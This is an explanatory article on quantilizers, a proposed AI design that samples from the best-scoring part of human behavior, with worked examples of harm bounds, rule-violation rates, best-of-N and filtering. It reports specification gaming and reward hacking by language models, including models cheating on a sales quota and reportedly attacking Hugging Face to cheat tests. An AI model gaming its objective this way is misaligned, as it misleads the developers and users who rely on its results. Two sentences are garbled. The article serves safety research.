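# Borderline acts in a quantilizer's base distribution of human behavior

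## Quantilizers, base distributions and borderline acts

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that takes the acts people might plausibly perform in a situation, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the idea in forum posts of September 2015 and January 2016 and in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. The design uses human behavior as a safeguard, since people rarely do anything catastrophic and an agent that samples from what they do should rarely do so either.

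People do break rules, though, often in small ways. They drive a little over the limit, or log a sale a day early to make the month's target. Bending a rule often brings a better result, so an agent that draws from the high-scoring end of human behavior may draw a lot of rule-bending. The amount, and whether designers could reduce it by filtering rule-breaking out of the behavior the agent samples from, depend on some simple mathematics and on how people behave.

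### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

Designers can't write down everything they care about, so the agent compares acts by a proxy utility, U, which leaves some of it out. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If some trade wins the most money because it crashes the market, an agent that maximizes U will make that trade, since U doesn't count the crash as a loss.

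Real systems do this on a smaller scale. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximized its points by going in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is usually called specification gaming, which Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define as an act that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. Every frontier language model they tested did it at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards high-scoring answers), and found that the training raised the rate of specification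 gaming by between 32% and 170%. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a more drastic case, in which OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

One of the eight settings in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is much more mundane. On the last day of the quarter, the model has to record confirmed sales, and the valid ones fall short of its quota. In its emails it finds ways to close the gap, such as logging another person's sale as its own or confirming a sale at too steep a discount. Plenty of human sales staff have thought of such shortcuts, unlike circling for boosts, which would hardly occur to a human racer. Taylor's proposal deals much better with shortcuts people would never take than with ones they already take.

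### The procedure, on ten acts

A quantilizer needs a proxy utility U, a base distribution γ (gamma) that assigns a probability to each act, and a fraction q between 0 and 1 that sets how selective the agent is. Here, γ weights acts by how likely people are to do them. The hidden cost c of an act is the harm it does that U does not count. The agent never sees c, and the designers may not know it either.

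Suppose an agent has to get a parcel across a city, and U counts only the minutes saved. The table lists ten ways to do this, from the highest score to the lowest, with made-up numbers. The hidden cost is expected harm to other people, in arbitrary units.

| Act | γ (probability that a driver does it) | U (minutes saved) | c (hidden cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the pedestrian precinct | 1% | 15 | 40 |
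| Run two red lights | 2% | 12 | 10 |
| Drive 15 km/h over the limit | 7% | 9 | 2 |
| Drive 5 km/h over the limit | 20% | 6 | 0.5 |
| Take the ring road at the limit | 15% | 5 | 0 |
| Take the main road at the limit | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| Take the main road, a little under the limit | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| Take the back streets | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Stop for fuel on the way | 6% | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for the rush hour to end | 4% | 0 | 0 |

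With q = 0.1, the quantilizer goes down the list from the top until it has collected 10% of the probability, which need not be a tenth of the acts. Here the precinct, the red lights and the 15 km/h excess add up to exactly 10%. The quantilizer discards everything below them and multiplies their human probabilities by ten so that they sum to one. It then cuts through the precinct with probability 10%, runs the lights with probability 20% and speeds by 15 km/h with probability 70%.

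With q = 0.2, the cutoff falls in the middle of a row. The top three acts supply 10%, and the agent takes the other 10% from the 20% of drivers who exceed the limit by 5 km/h. The four acts then have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%. The act at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, as in Carey's general definition.

At q = 1 the agent discards nothing and imitates people, fuel stops included. As q shrinks towards 0 it behaves more like a maximizer, and in this example it drives through the precinct every time once q is 0.01 or less. Even then it maximizes only within what people do. A bomb threat that emptied the roads might save twenty minutes, and an unrestricted maximizer would phone one in. But if no driver would ever do so, the threat has zero probability under γ and the quantilizer will not choose it at any q. MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human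 and a maximizer, with U steering it towards useful results and γ towards predictable ways of getting them.

Taylor also meant the design to fix a problem with satisficing, an older idea in which an agent settles for any act that is good enough. The standard objection is that building a maximizer to do the job may well be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do that if people in its position rarely would.

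### What the guarantee promises

The density ratio of an act is the number of times likelier it is under the agent than under the base distribution. For a quantilizer it is never more than 1/q. A limit on the hidden cost follows. Write $Q_q$ for the distribution of acts that the quantilizer produces. Then, as long as hidden cost is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)].$$

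On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much hidden harm as the people it samples from, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. In the parcel example, the drivers' average hidden harm is 0.84. The 0.1-quantilizer's average is 7.4, below its limit of 8.4, and the 0.2-quantilizer's is 3.95, below its limit of 4.2. An agent that always takes the precinct does 40, about 48 times the human average.

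The guarantee is useful because it holds for every non-negative c, so the designers don't have to know which acts carry the harm or why. Knowing that people do little harm on average is enough to bound the agent's expected harm. Taylor also proved that, among all agents that keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy utility, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best-scoring acts and none on the rest.

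A quantilizer relies on a strong assumption about the people whose behavior makes up its base distribution. Carey compares them to a teacher, who may leave something out of the explicit instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. Nothing in U indicates that the parcel agent should keep out of the precinct. The agent gets that information only from the 99 drivers in 100 who keep out.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the reasoning with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random is very likely safe, even without inspecting it. Someone who searches the whole heap for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test of quality may end up with the rotten one, since the test may favor rot. Picking at random from the best-scoring part of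 the heap falls between the two, because the rotten apple may be in that part, but there will be other apples that could be picked instead.

Demski and Garrabrant also use the guarantee to choose q, by dividing the base distribution's average error by the largest expected error the designer will accept. In the parcel example, a designer who could tolerate an expected error of 4.2 would divide 0.84 by 4.2 and get q = 0.2. Demski and Garrabrant then ask where "trusted" distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. They also worry that designers will be tempted to lower q, because doing so seems to improve performance while it raises the risk of a failure that may be sudden.

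That question about trust seems to me-free arithmetic the weakest point of the scheme.

 Put plainly, the arithmetic is sound, and the scheme is weakest where it has to trust the people behind γ.

### Best-of-N, the practical relative

*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A closely related procedure, best-of-N, is in everyday use. The system draws N acts from a base policy (whatever produces its acts by default, such as a language model answering a question), scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the underlying model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat models, which do extra computation for each answer.

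Best-of-N has the same kind of cap. It can return an act only if the act is among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N times the act's probability on a single draw. The density ratio is therefore at most N, so N corresponds to 1/q. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact ratio in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. If F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the act, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, the ratio is (Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ) / (F − F⁻). For the pedestrian precinct, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.99, so with N = 10 the ratio is about 9.6, just under the cap.

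Best-of-10 still differs from a 0.1-quantilizer. Ten draws from the parcel table contain nothing from the top tenth about 35% of the time, and best-of-10 then returns something milder, usually the 5 km/h excess. Its average hidden cost is about 6.4, a little below the quantilizer's 7.4. We can therefore learn a good deal about quantilizers from experiments on best-of-N, but the exact numbers will differ.

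Like a quantilizer, best-of-N returns only what the base policy could have produced. However, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that more draws can expose rarer mistakes in the scorer, and that an error that is rare under the base model may become common after selection. Schweisthal and colleagues show this effect with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the selected answer's score kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

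### Acts near the line

Human conduct seldom divides cleanly into acceptable and unacceptable acts. A borderline act is one near the prohibition line, the point at which an act becomes forbidden. It may fall on either side of the line, or its side may be disputed. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the limit is the prohibition line, and any speed above it is a violation. Driving at 48 km/h is legal and driving at 53 is a violation, but both are borderline. A reading of 51 on a speedometer that may be off by 2 km/h is disputable. Driving at 90 is a violation but not borderline.

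Driving at 53 on an empty road crosses the line but has almost no hidden cost, because it does almost no harm, and an act can be legal and very harmful. The 1/q guarantee covers average harm and has no term for crossing the line unless the designers count each violation as a cost.

The first question is how selection affects borderline acts, namely whether drawing from the high-scoring end of human behavior yields more violations than people commit, and whether it yields worse ones. The second is whether designers can improve the outcome by changing the base distribution before the agent samples from it. They might filter it by removing flagged acts, either from the distribution itself or from the data a system learns it from. Or they might reweight it, making some acts more likely and others less likely without removing any. Either change alters which acts rank highest, and so which acts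 the agent draws from.

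## What the guarantee allows when people already break the rule

The 1/q guarantee is about harm, but its proof also works for rule-breaking. If people break a rule with probability p, a quantilizer breaks it with probability at most p/q. This is strong protection for a rule that people hardly ever break, but it may be no protection for one they break every day.

### From harm to violations

The proof starts with the density ratio, which is exactly 1/q for an act above the cutoff and zero for an act below it. For the act at the cutoff it can't exceed 1/q either, because this act and the ones above it hold at least q of the human probability between them, so multiplying them all by 1/q would already give a total of one or more. The expected hidden cost is then

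$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \;=\; \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The middle step replaces each probability with one at least as large. This is valid only if no cost is negative, since otherwise the replacement could lower the total.

Nothing in the proof depends on what c measures. Let c be 1 for every violation and 0 for every other act, and its average is simply the probability of a violation. Since no probability exceeds 1,

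$$P_{Q_q}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

How close the agent comes to this limit depends on how well violations score. If s is the share of human violations that land in the top q, the agent's violation rate is exactly ps/q. When breaking the rule brings no advantage, s equals q and the agent violates as often as people do. When violations are mostly blunders that score badly, the agent violates less often than people do. Its violation rate reaches p/q when every human violation lands in the top q, so that s is 1.

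The parcel example is of this last kind. Thirty percent of the drivers break the law, and every unlawful act saves more time than every lawful one. A 0.5-quantilizer therefore breaks the law on 60% of its trips, and a quantilizer with q at 0.3 or less breaks it on every trip. This includes the two quantilizers worked out earlier, with q at 0.1 and 0.2, even though their hidden harm stays within its limit. The bound rules nothing out when q is no larger than p, because the top fraction could then consist entirely of violations.

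A quantilizer that takes a bad act as often as the guarantee allows can still do better on average than people do. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, each with probability 49%, and have acceptability 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with probability 2% and acceptability 0.4, but a flawed reward ranks it highest, just ahead of the best output. A maximizer always picks the hack. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it 20% of the time, which is the limit p/q (0.02/0.1), and otherwise picks the best output. Its average acceptability is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution. At q = 0.5, the hack's share falls to 4% and the average rises to 0.88. Mild selection helps here because the output ranked just below the hack is good and far more common.

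The most harm a q-quantilizer can do on average is the average harm of the most harmful fraction q of human behavior. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) uses the same measure, called conditional value at risk, for the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the highest average cost an adversary could cause by making outcomes more likely, each by a factor of at most 1/α. In the parcel example, the worst tenth of behavior has an average harm of 7.4, and the 0.1-quantilizer does exactly that much harm because the acts that save the most time are also the most harmful. If a fraction p of human acts are violations, the worst fraction q consists entirely of violations when p is at least q, and otherwise includes all of them, so the quantilizer's chance of a violation is at most min(1, p/q).

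Designers can apply the bound separately to grave and trivial violations. Only 1% of drivers cut through the precinct, so the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 10% of the time, however often it speeds. Designers can also let c be the number of km/h over the speed limit. Drivers exceed the limit by 2.05 km/h on average, so the bound for the 0.1-quantilizer's average is 20.5 km/h, and its actual average is 10.5 km/h. Selection can therefore make violations larger as well as more frequent. The average can grow by at most a factor of 1/q, but the bound doesn't limit the size of any one violation.

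### Choosing q from a tolerated rate

Designers who know p and will accept violations at a rate t can rearrange the formula and require q ≥ p/t. If people break the rule 2% of the time and the designers will accept 5%, q must be at least 0.4. Demski and Garrabrant give the same condition for average error, and here the error is a violation.

A q of 0.4 allows little selection. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average act of a 0.4-quantilizer scores 0.97 standard deviations above the human average, compared with 1.75 for a 0.1-quantilizer. To guarantee that the agent violates the rule no more often than people do, designers must set q to 1, which makes the agent copy people. No value of q guarantees that it will violate the rule less often than people do.

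They also have to know p, and any error in it changes the worst case in proportion. With q at 0.4, a true rate of 4% instead of 2% raises the worst case from 5% to 10%. Rare violations are hard to measure. Someone who watches 300 independent acts and sees no violation can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 1%. Keeping the worst case within 5% would then still require a q of at least 0.2. Rates measured among real people are often much higher than 1%.

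Where score and hidden cost are on the same scale, designers can instead choose q to maximize the guaranteed value, which is the expected score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost of human behavior. Suppose scores are normally distributed and both quantities are measured in standard deviations of the score. With k = 0.05, the best q is about 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 1.25 above the average human score. With k = 0.2, the best q is about 0.31 and the guaranteed value falls to 0.49. The worse people behave, the more closely a cautious designer has to keep the agent to ordinary human behavior, even though that behavior is the source of the hidden cost.

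Another approach lets the agent set q from what its user reports. Suppose a person reports a 99% chance of succeeding at a task. If that report is accurate, the person has at most about a 1% chance of choosing an act that would ruin the task. An agent that draws five acts from the person's habits and takes the most promising one then ruins the task at most 5% of the time. More generally, if the person's chance of failure is ε, the agent's chance of causing one is at most ε/q, and the agent can pick a q at which the likely gain outweighs that risk.

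On hard tasks people expect to fail in the end, which makes ε large, but they seldom expect to fail in the next few minutes. So the agent takes over only briefly, hands control back, waits for a new report and repeats. If the person still expects no early failure, the agent can treat an improved forecast as mostly genuine. But ε includes only what the person regards as failure, so it can miss rule-bending. A salesperson who sees nothing wrong with logging a sale a day early won't count it, and the agent will then choose q as if it never happened.

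### When breaking the rule pays

The parcel example is an extreme case because every violation scores higher than every lawful act. More often, bending a rule helps on average, but plenty of people do well without it. Suppose that 5% of acts are violations and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for lawful acts and 1 for violations. A typical violation then scores higher than about 84% of lawful acts.

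| q | Share of violations among the agent's acts | Bound, min(1, p/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 54% | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the agent breaks the rule about 3.6 times as often as people do, while the bound allows up to ten times as often. The actual rate is lower because only about 36% of people's violations score in the top tenth. At q = 0.01, the bound no longer rules anything out, although nearly two-thirds of the agent's acts still follow the rule.

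The share keeps rising because each extra point of score multiplies the odds that an act is a violation by e, about 2.7. Those odds are 1 to 19 in the population as a whole, but above a score of about 3.4 an act is more likely than not to be a violation. As q approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, even though violations score only modestly higher on average.

The share of violations depends heavily on how much higher they score than clean acts. If they averaged 2 points more instead of 1, the share at q = 0.1 would be 35%. If they averaged the same, it would stay at 5% for every q. To predict how a quantilizer will behave, designers therefore need to know both p and how much breaking the rule helps. If they know only p, they can only say that the share is at most min(1, p/q).

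### Why no other strategy has a better worst case

If the designers know only the average hidden harm from human behavior, no other way of combining imitation and optimization can keep the high scores with a smaller multiplier on harm.

An agent's largest density ratio, r, is the factor by which it raises the probability of the act it favors most compared with people. If all the hidden cost lies on that act, the agent's average cost is r times the human average. This is the worst case, so designers who want a worst-case multiplier of at most 1/q must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all agents that do so. Likewise, if the forbidden act is the one the agent favors most, its violation rate is r times the human rate.

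Carey considers some popular mixtures that do much worse. These algorithms add a score for imitation to a score for performance and take the single act with the highest total. When acts vary continuously, as steering angles do, the probability that a person takes any exact act is zero. If an agent picks one such act, its density ratio has no limit, so the harm it might do has no limit either.

The argument assumes that designers know nothing more about where the harm lies. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) points out that discarding the very top can be better if the proxy is known to get worse faster than the usual assumption allows. In the parcel example, suppose an agent skipped the top tenth and sampled from the next fifth. Its hidden cost would be 0.5, less than the drivers' average of 0.84, but it would still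 break the law on every trip by driving 5 km/h over the limit.

### What the demonstrations must be like

Carey makes the assumption about people precise by calling demonstrations (recorded acts, usually by people) *k-adequate* if their average hidden cost is at most k. The quantilizer's hidden cost is then at most k/q, if no act has a negative hidden cost (a hidden benefit). For violations, k equals p.

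The ban on hidden benefits rules out a common situation. Suppose a sales team of ten is ranked by revenue. Nine members each do 1 unit of good that revenue doesn't count, for example by talking a customer out of the wrong product. The tenth sells people things they don't need and does 9 units of damage. The average hidden cost is zero, so the team looks adequate. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by revenue may well copy only the tenth member and do 9 units of damage every time.

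Carey's extended theorem covers this case. If no act has a hidden benefit greater than b, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most

$$\frac{k}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right) b.$$

With k = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.1, that comes to 9, which is the damage in the example. The averages don't show the harm because decent acts offset it, and selection removes those acts. Taylor worried about a much larger version of this problem. Ordinary acts may have enormous good and bad consequences far in the future that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer might keep the bad consequences without the good ones.

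Carey also considers cases where hidden benefits have no limit. If hidden harm can't exceed some known amount, the best guarantee comes from either a maximizer, whose loss is at most that amount, or an imitator, whose loss averages at most k. No quantilizer in between does better. If hidden harm is also unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other agent does some acts more often than people do and others less often, so it could cause unlimited harm through the first group and miss unlimited benefit from the second. Minor rule-bending arguably belongs under limited harm. If the worst consequence of an early sales entry is a small correction next month, the case for quantilizing instead of maximizing is weaker than it looks, though designers would have to be confident about that limit.

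Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. They prove that if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They get positive results only by limiting how many states (situations the agent can be in) have corrupt rewards. They consider assuming instead that observed and true rewards are always close, but their examples violate that assumption because a corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

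The same requirement applies to best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how it fails when the scorer is accurate only on typical samples from the language model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a guarantee that depends on how well the base policy covers good answers and how large the scorer's error is. Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than the scorer's error, so a thousandfold reduction in the scorer's error reduces the guaranteed error only about a hundredfold. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers, which might well stop a bizarre exploit but would do little about a habit that is already typical.

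### Teachers who teach to the test

Whether k is small depends on why the demonstrators behave as they do. Suppose a school hires a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold on a test. Some of these teachers teach well, while others drill their pupils on the test, which raises scores but leaves them learning less. Choosing at random from these teachers works if only a limited share of them rely on drilling.

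If teachers know that schools hire by test scores, all of them may drill their pupils as hard as they can. A school then can't know in advance any limit on k. If all teachers drill and drilling is against the rules, p is 1, so the bound min(1, p/q) is 1 for every q. Even exact imitation wouldn't help, because there would be no honest teachers to imitate.

Many teachers care whether their pupils learn, and the way the school pays them can affect how far they act on that concern. If pay depends only on reaching a fixed score, a good teacher who expects to reach it anyway has no reason to drill pupils for the test, while a weak teacher still does. The pool then includes teachers whose pupils score high without drilling. If pay rises with every extra point, even good teachers have a reason to drill.

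I​n my-free terms the reply succeeds only under its own conditions.

It depends on teachers who care about something other than the score, and on a threshold they can reach honestly. Designers who collect demonstrations from people should therefore ask what those people were paid for. If their employer ranked them by the same proxy U that the quantilizer uses, they have been under pressure to raise U for years, and the violations in the base distribution are likely to be the ones that score well.

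### When only violations score well

A quantilizer works best when many acts score well with little hidden harm and only the very highest-scoring acts are harmful. A moderate q then includes many good acts and few harmful ones. If q is too large, the agent often chooses mediocre acts, and if q is too small, it chooses only from the harmful ones.

Sometimes no q works because the only way to score well is to do harm. The sales task of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes close to this, since every way of meeting the quota involves a sale that shouldn't count. If U is 1 for meeting the quota and 0 for missing it, a quantilizer with a small q will choose among ways to cheat. Random selection can't fix this because the problem is the quota itself.

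A quantilizer's chance of choosing a dishonest act depends on how common honest success is compared with dishonest success. Everitt and colleagues likewise find that quantilizing helps when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. If 20% of human acts reach a high score honestly and 2% reach it by cheating, a random pick from the high-scoring acts is dishonest one time in eleven. If only 4% reach it honestly and 2% still reach it by cheating, the pick is dishonest one time in three. Designers can sometimes improve the ratio by changing the task, for instance by capping U at a level people can reach legitimately and making sure the legitimate means are available.

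An agent could pick from all acts that score within some percentage of the best, rather than from a fixed fraction of human behavior. This avoids mediocre acts but removes the cap on the density ratio. In the parcel example, the acts within 20% of the best score are driving through the precinct and running red lights. Together they make up 3% of what drivers do, so the agent raises the probability of each about 33-fold. It does an average of 20 units of harm, compared with 7.4 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

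### How little selection it takes to find a habit

The fraction q also corresponds to log₂(1/q) bits of selection. In a long list of acts drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction. The first such act therefore usually appears around position 1/q, and writing down that position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer that could output only that many bits would do roughly as well as the quantilizer.

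Selecting a habit that 5% of people have takes about 4.3 bits, while selecting an act that one person in a billion would do takes about 30 bits. A quantilizer with 10 bits of selection (a q of about 0.001) will do the one-in-a-billion act at most about once in a million decisions. But it can adopt the 5% habit every time if the habit scores well enough.

Some people have also used the comparison to object to quantilizers in general. If a quantilizer amounts to an optimizer with a short output, anyone who doubts that limiting an AI's output makes it safe has the same reason to doubt quantilizers. The objection has some force for a very capable agent, but it does not refute the 1/q guarantee, which depends only on the density ratio.

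### Many decisions in a row

So far the agent has made one decision, but real agents make many. If a quantilizer chooses separately each time, the density ratio for a sequence of T decisions can be as high as (1/q)ᵀ.

Whether this matters depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose people log a sale early on 5% of days, independently from day to day, and q is 0.1. Over five days, people do it 0.25 times on average and the agent at most 2.5 times, which is still a factor of ten. But if the harm comes only when it happens on all five days, because the accounts are then wrong for a whole week, the gap is much larger. People do that about once in 3.2 million weeks, while the agent may do it once in 32 weeks, or 100,000 times as often.

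Taylor gives a deliberately extreme example in which a trading agent buys or sells one share each minute. Its base distribution is a coin flip, so no decision can be more than twice as likely as it is under that distribution. Elsewhere, a computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out a dangerous program, the agent would still have done nothing unusual in any given minute. Quantilizing each decision independently wouldn't produce that sequence, but the example shows that limiting each decision separately doesn't limit the sequence as a whole.

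Designers could have the agent quantilize over entire plans, which brings the factor back to 1/q but reduces the total selection. A q of 0.4 supplies about 1.3 bits of selection for the whole plan, compared with 26 bits across twenty separate decisions. Long plans by ordinary people also nearly always contain some rule-breaking. If people break the rule in 2% of decisions, a third of their twenty-decision plans and 98% of their two-hundred-decision plans contain at least one violation. For plans that long, p is close to 1 and the bound on "at least one violation" is useless, though the bound on rare and dangerous patterns still holds.

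Long tasks are especially risky when one violation makes the rest of the task easier. Thomas Kwa's 2024 forum post *The murderous shortcut* describes a game in which an agent must place N toy bricks in a row while a human operator watches. At each step, the agent places a sound brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and places a brick as well. Kwa looks only at the sequences that complete the tower, much as a quantilizer would.

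If wobbly bricks are acceptable, pressing the button to kill the operator gives the agent no lasting advantage, and the operator is likely to survive until the tower is about 10²⁰ bricks long. If the operator instead knocks the tower over whenever the agent uses a wobbly brick, killing the operator doubles the number of ways to succeed at every later step. The odds that the agent kills the operator then roughly double with each brick added, and at 75 bricks the agent is more than 99% likely to have done so. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

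At 75 bricks, p/q is above 1 in both versions, so the bound rules out nothing in either. The difference between them comes entirely from what the forbidden act makes possible later. Logging one sale early gains only that sale, while faking a safety certificate that lets every later shortcut pass inspection is much more like pressing the button.

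## What filtering and reweighting do to the sampled acts

Filtering or reweighting the base distribution γ can lower the rate of known violations in it. But the agent still picks from the top of whatever remains, so on a road it picks from the fastest driving that the designers left in.

### How much a filter improves the bound

Suppose a filter flags acts that people do with total probability m. Let k be the average hidden cost of human behavior, and let h be the share of that cost that comes from the flagged acts. Deleting them leaves a cost of (1 − h)k, and the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1/(1 − m) so that they sum to one again. A quantilizer that samples from the filtered distribution therefore satisfies

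$$\mathbb{E}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{1-h}{1-m}\,k.$$

The new factor is below 1 only if h exceeds m, so the flagged acts have to be more harmful than the average act. A filter that deletes 5% of acts multiplies the bound by 0.42 if those acts account for 60% of the harm, but raises it by about 3% if they account for only 2%.

Designers can estimate h only for harms they have thought of. For any other harm, the worst case is that the deleted acts carried none of it, so h is 0 and the bound rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). The size of this increase depends on how common the deleted acts are. Deleting 1% of acts raises the bound by only about 1%, but if 70% of acts bend a rule and the filter deletes them all, the bound on every unforeseen harm more than triples. This matters because much of the appeal of the 1/q guarantee was that it covered harms nobody had listed.

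### A filter is a change of ranking

Filtering γ and then taking the top fraction q gives the same agent as leaving γ unfiltered, ranking every flagged act last, and taking the top q(1 − m). Filtering keeps 1 − m of the original probability, so the top fraction q of the filtered distribution contains q(1 − m) of the original probability. Both procedures therefore select the same acts, the highest-scoring unflagged ones.

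A filter therefore works like correcting the proxy utility U with a huge penalty for flagged acts and using a smaller q. Like U, it covers only what its designers remembered to include. The agent still chooses only acts that people do, but from a smaller share of them.

Filtering also increases computing time. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how someone might build a quantilizer today by taking a trusted policy, estimating the cutoff score from samples, and drawing until an act scores above it. With a filter, the builder also throws away flagged draws, so each usable act takes 1/(q(1 − m)) draws on average. This number equals the worst-case multiplier for unforeseen harm.

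### Speeds on a road

In this example, drivers' speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 3 mph over the limit and a standard deviation of 6 mph, so about 69% of drivers exceed the limit. U rises with speed, and q is 0.1. These numbers are made up, and measurements of real traffic come later. The last column of the table gives the worst-case multiplier for harms the filter does not test for.

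| Fastest speed the filter allows | Share of drivers deleted | Speeds the agent samples | Average | Multiplier for other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 10.7 mph over and above | 13.5 over | 10 |
| 5 mph over the limit | 37% | 4.0 to 5.0 over | 4.5 over | 16 |
| The limit | 69% | 0 to 0.5 under | 0.3 under | 32 |
| 5 mph under the limit | 91% | 5.0 to 5.3 under | 5.2 under | 110 |

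The filter at the speed limit stops the agent from speeding, but it also puts all of the agent's driving within half a mile per hour of the limit. Moving the filter to 5 mph below the limit makes the agent's speeds cluster even more closely below the new cutoff.

Human habit hardly affects where the strip lies. If drivers averaged 6 mph over the limit instead of 3, the agent with a filter at the limit would drive 0 to 0.4 mph below it. If they averaged exactly the limit, the agent would drive 0 to 0.75 mph below it. The distance from the limit therefore comes from the margin the designers build into the filter. Habit determines how large a multiplier that margin brings, which is 63 for the faster drivers and 20 for the slower ones.

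A filter that removes speeding can make another harm more common, one that its designers had no reason to test for. Suppose that 1% of drivers are tailgating a car that keeps to the limit, and that all of them are driving between 0 and 0.5 mph below it. The unfiltered agent never tailgates, because it copies only drivers who are at least 10.7 mph over the limit. The filtered agent draws from 3.1% of drivers, including all the tailgaters, so it tailgates on 32% of its trips.

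Designers can avoid much of this by raising q when they filter. If they set it to 0.1/0.31, or about 0.32, the agent again draws from 10% of the original probability, and the multiplier returns to 10. The agent then drives up to 1.9 mph below the limit, averages 0.9 mph below, and tailgates on 10% of its trips. Its average speed is about 0.6 mph lower than with q at 0.1. Most designers would probably accept that if they had any doubts about what else was in the strip.

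The remedy stops working when the filter deletes too much. Only 9% of drivers stay at least 5 mph below the limit, so even at a q of 1, where the agent just imitates those drivers, the multiplier is 11. They average 7.8 mph below the limit, and the agent can go faster only with a larger multiplier.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

Deleting two-thirds of all drivers is drastic, so designers might prefer to make speeding less likely without removing it. One natural choice multiplies the probability of each speed x by exp(−λx) and rescales. With λ at 0.25, every extra mile per hour lowers a driver's weight by 22%. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, completing the square gives

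$$e^{-\lambda x}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} \;\propto\; e^{-\left(x-(\mu-\lambda\sigma^2)\right)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The curve keeps its shape and shifts down by λσ², which here is 0.25 × 36 = 9 mph. The average driver now goes 6 mph under the limit, and the share who speed falls from 69% to 16%.

16% is still more than the top 10% that the agent draws from, so the agent speeds on every trip. That top tenth starts at 1.7 mph over the limit and averages 4.5 mph over. Anyone who checked only the reweighted data would see mostly careful drivers and might not expect this.

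A larger λ could reduce speeding to 1% of the agent's trips, but it would have to be about 0.6. The average driver in the reweighted data would then go 18.5 mph under the limit, and the agent 8 mph under. With a perfect filter, the agent never speeds and averages 0.3 mph under the limit. Reweighting also leaves the agent's speed dependent on how fast the original drivers went. If they had driven 3 mph faster, the reweighted agent would too, while the filtered agent's speed would barely change.

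The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* extends the 1/q guarantee to any reweighting. If L(a) is the weight of act a, the same bound holds with

$$q_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{average of } L \text{ over } \gamma}{\text{maximum of } L}.$$

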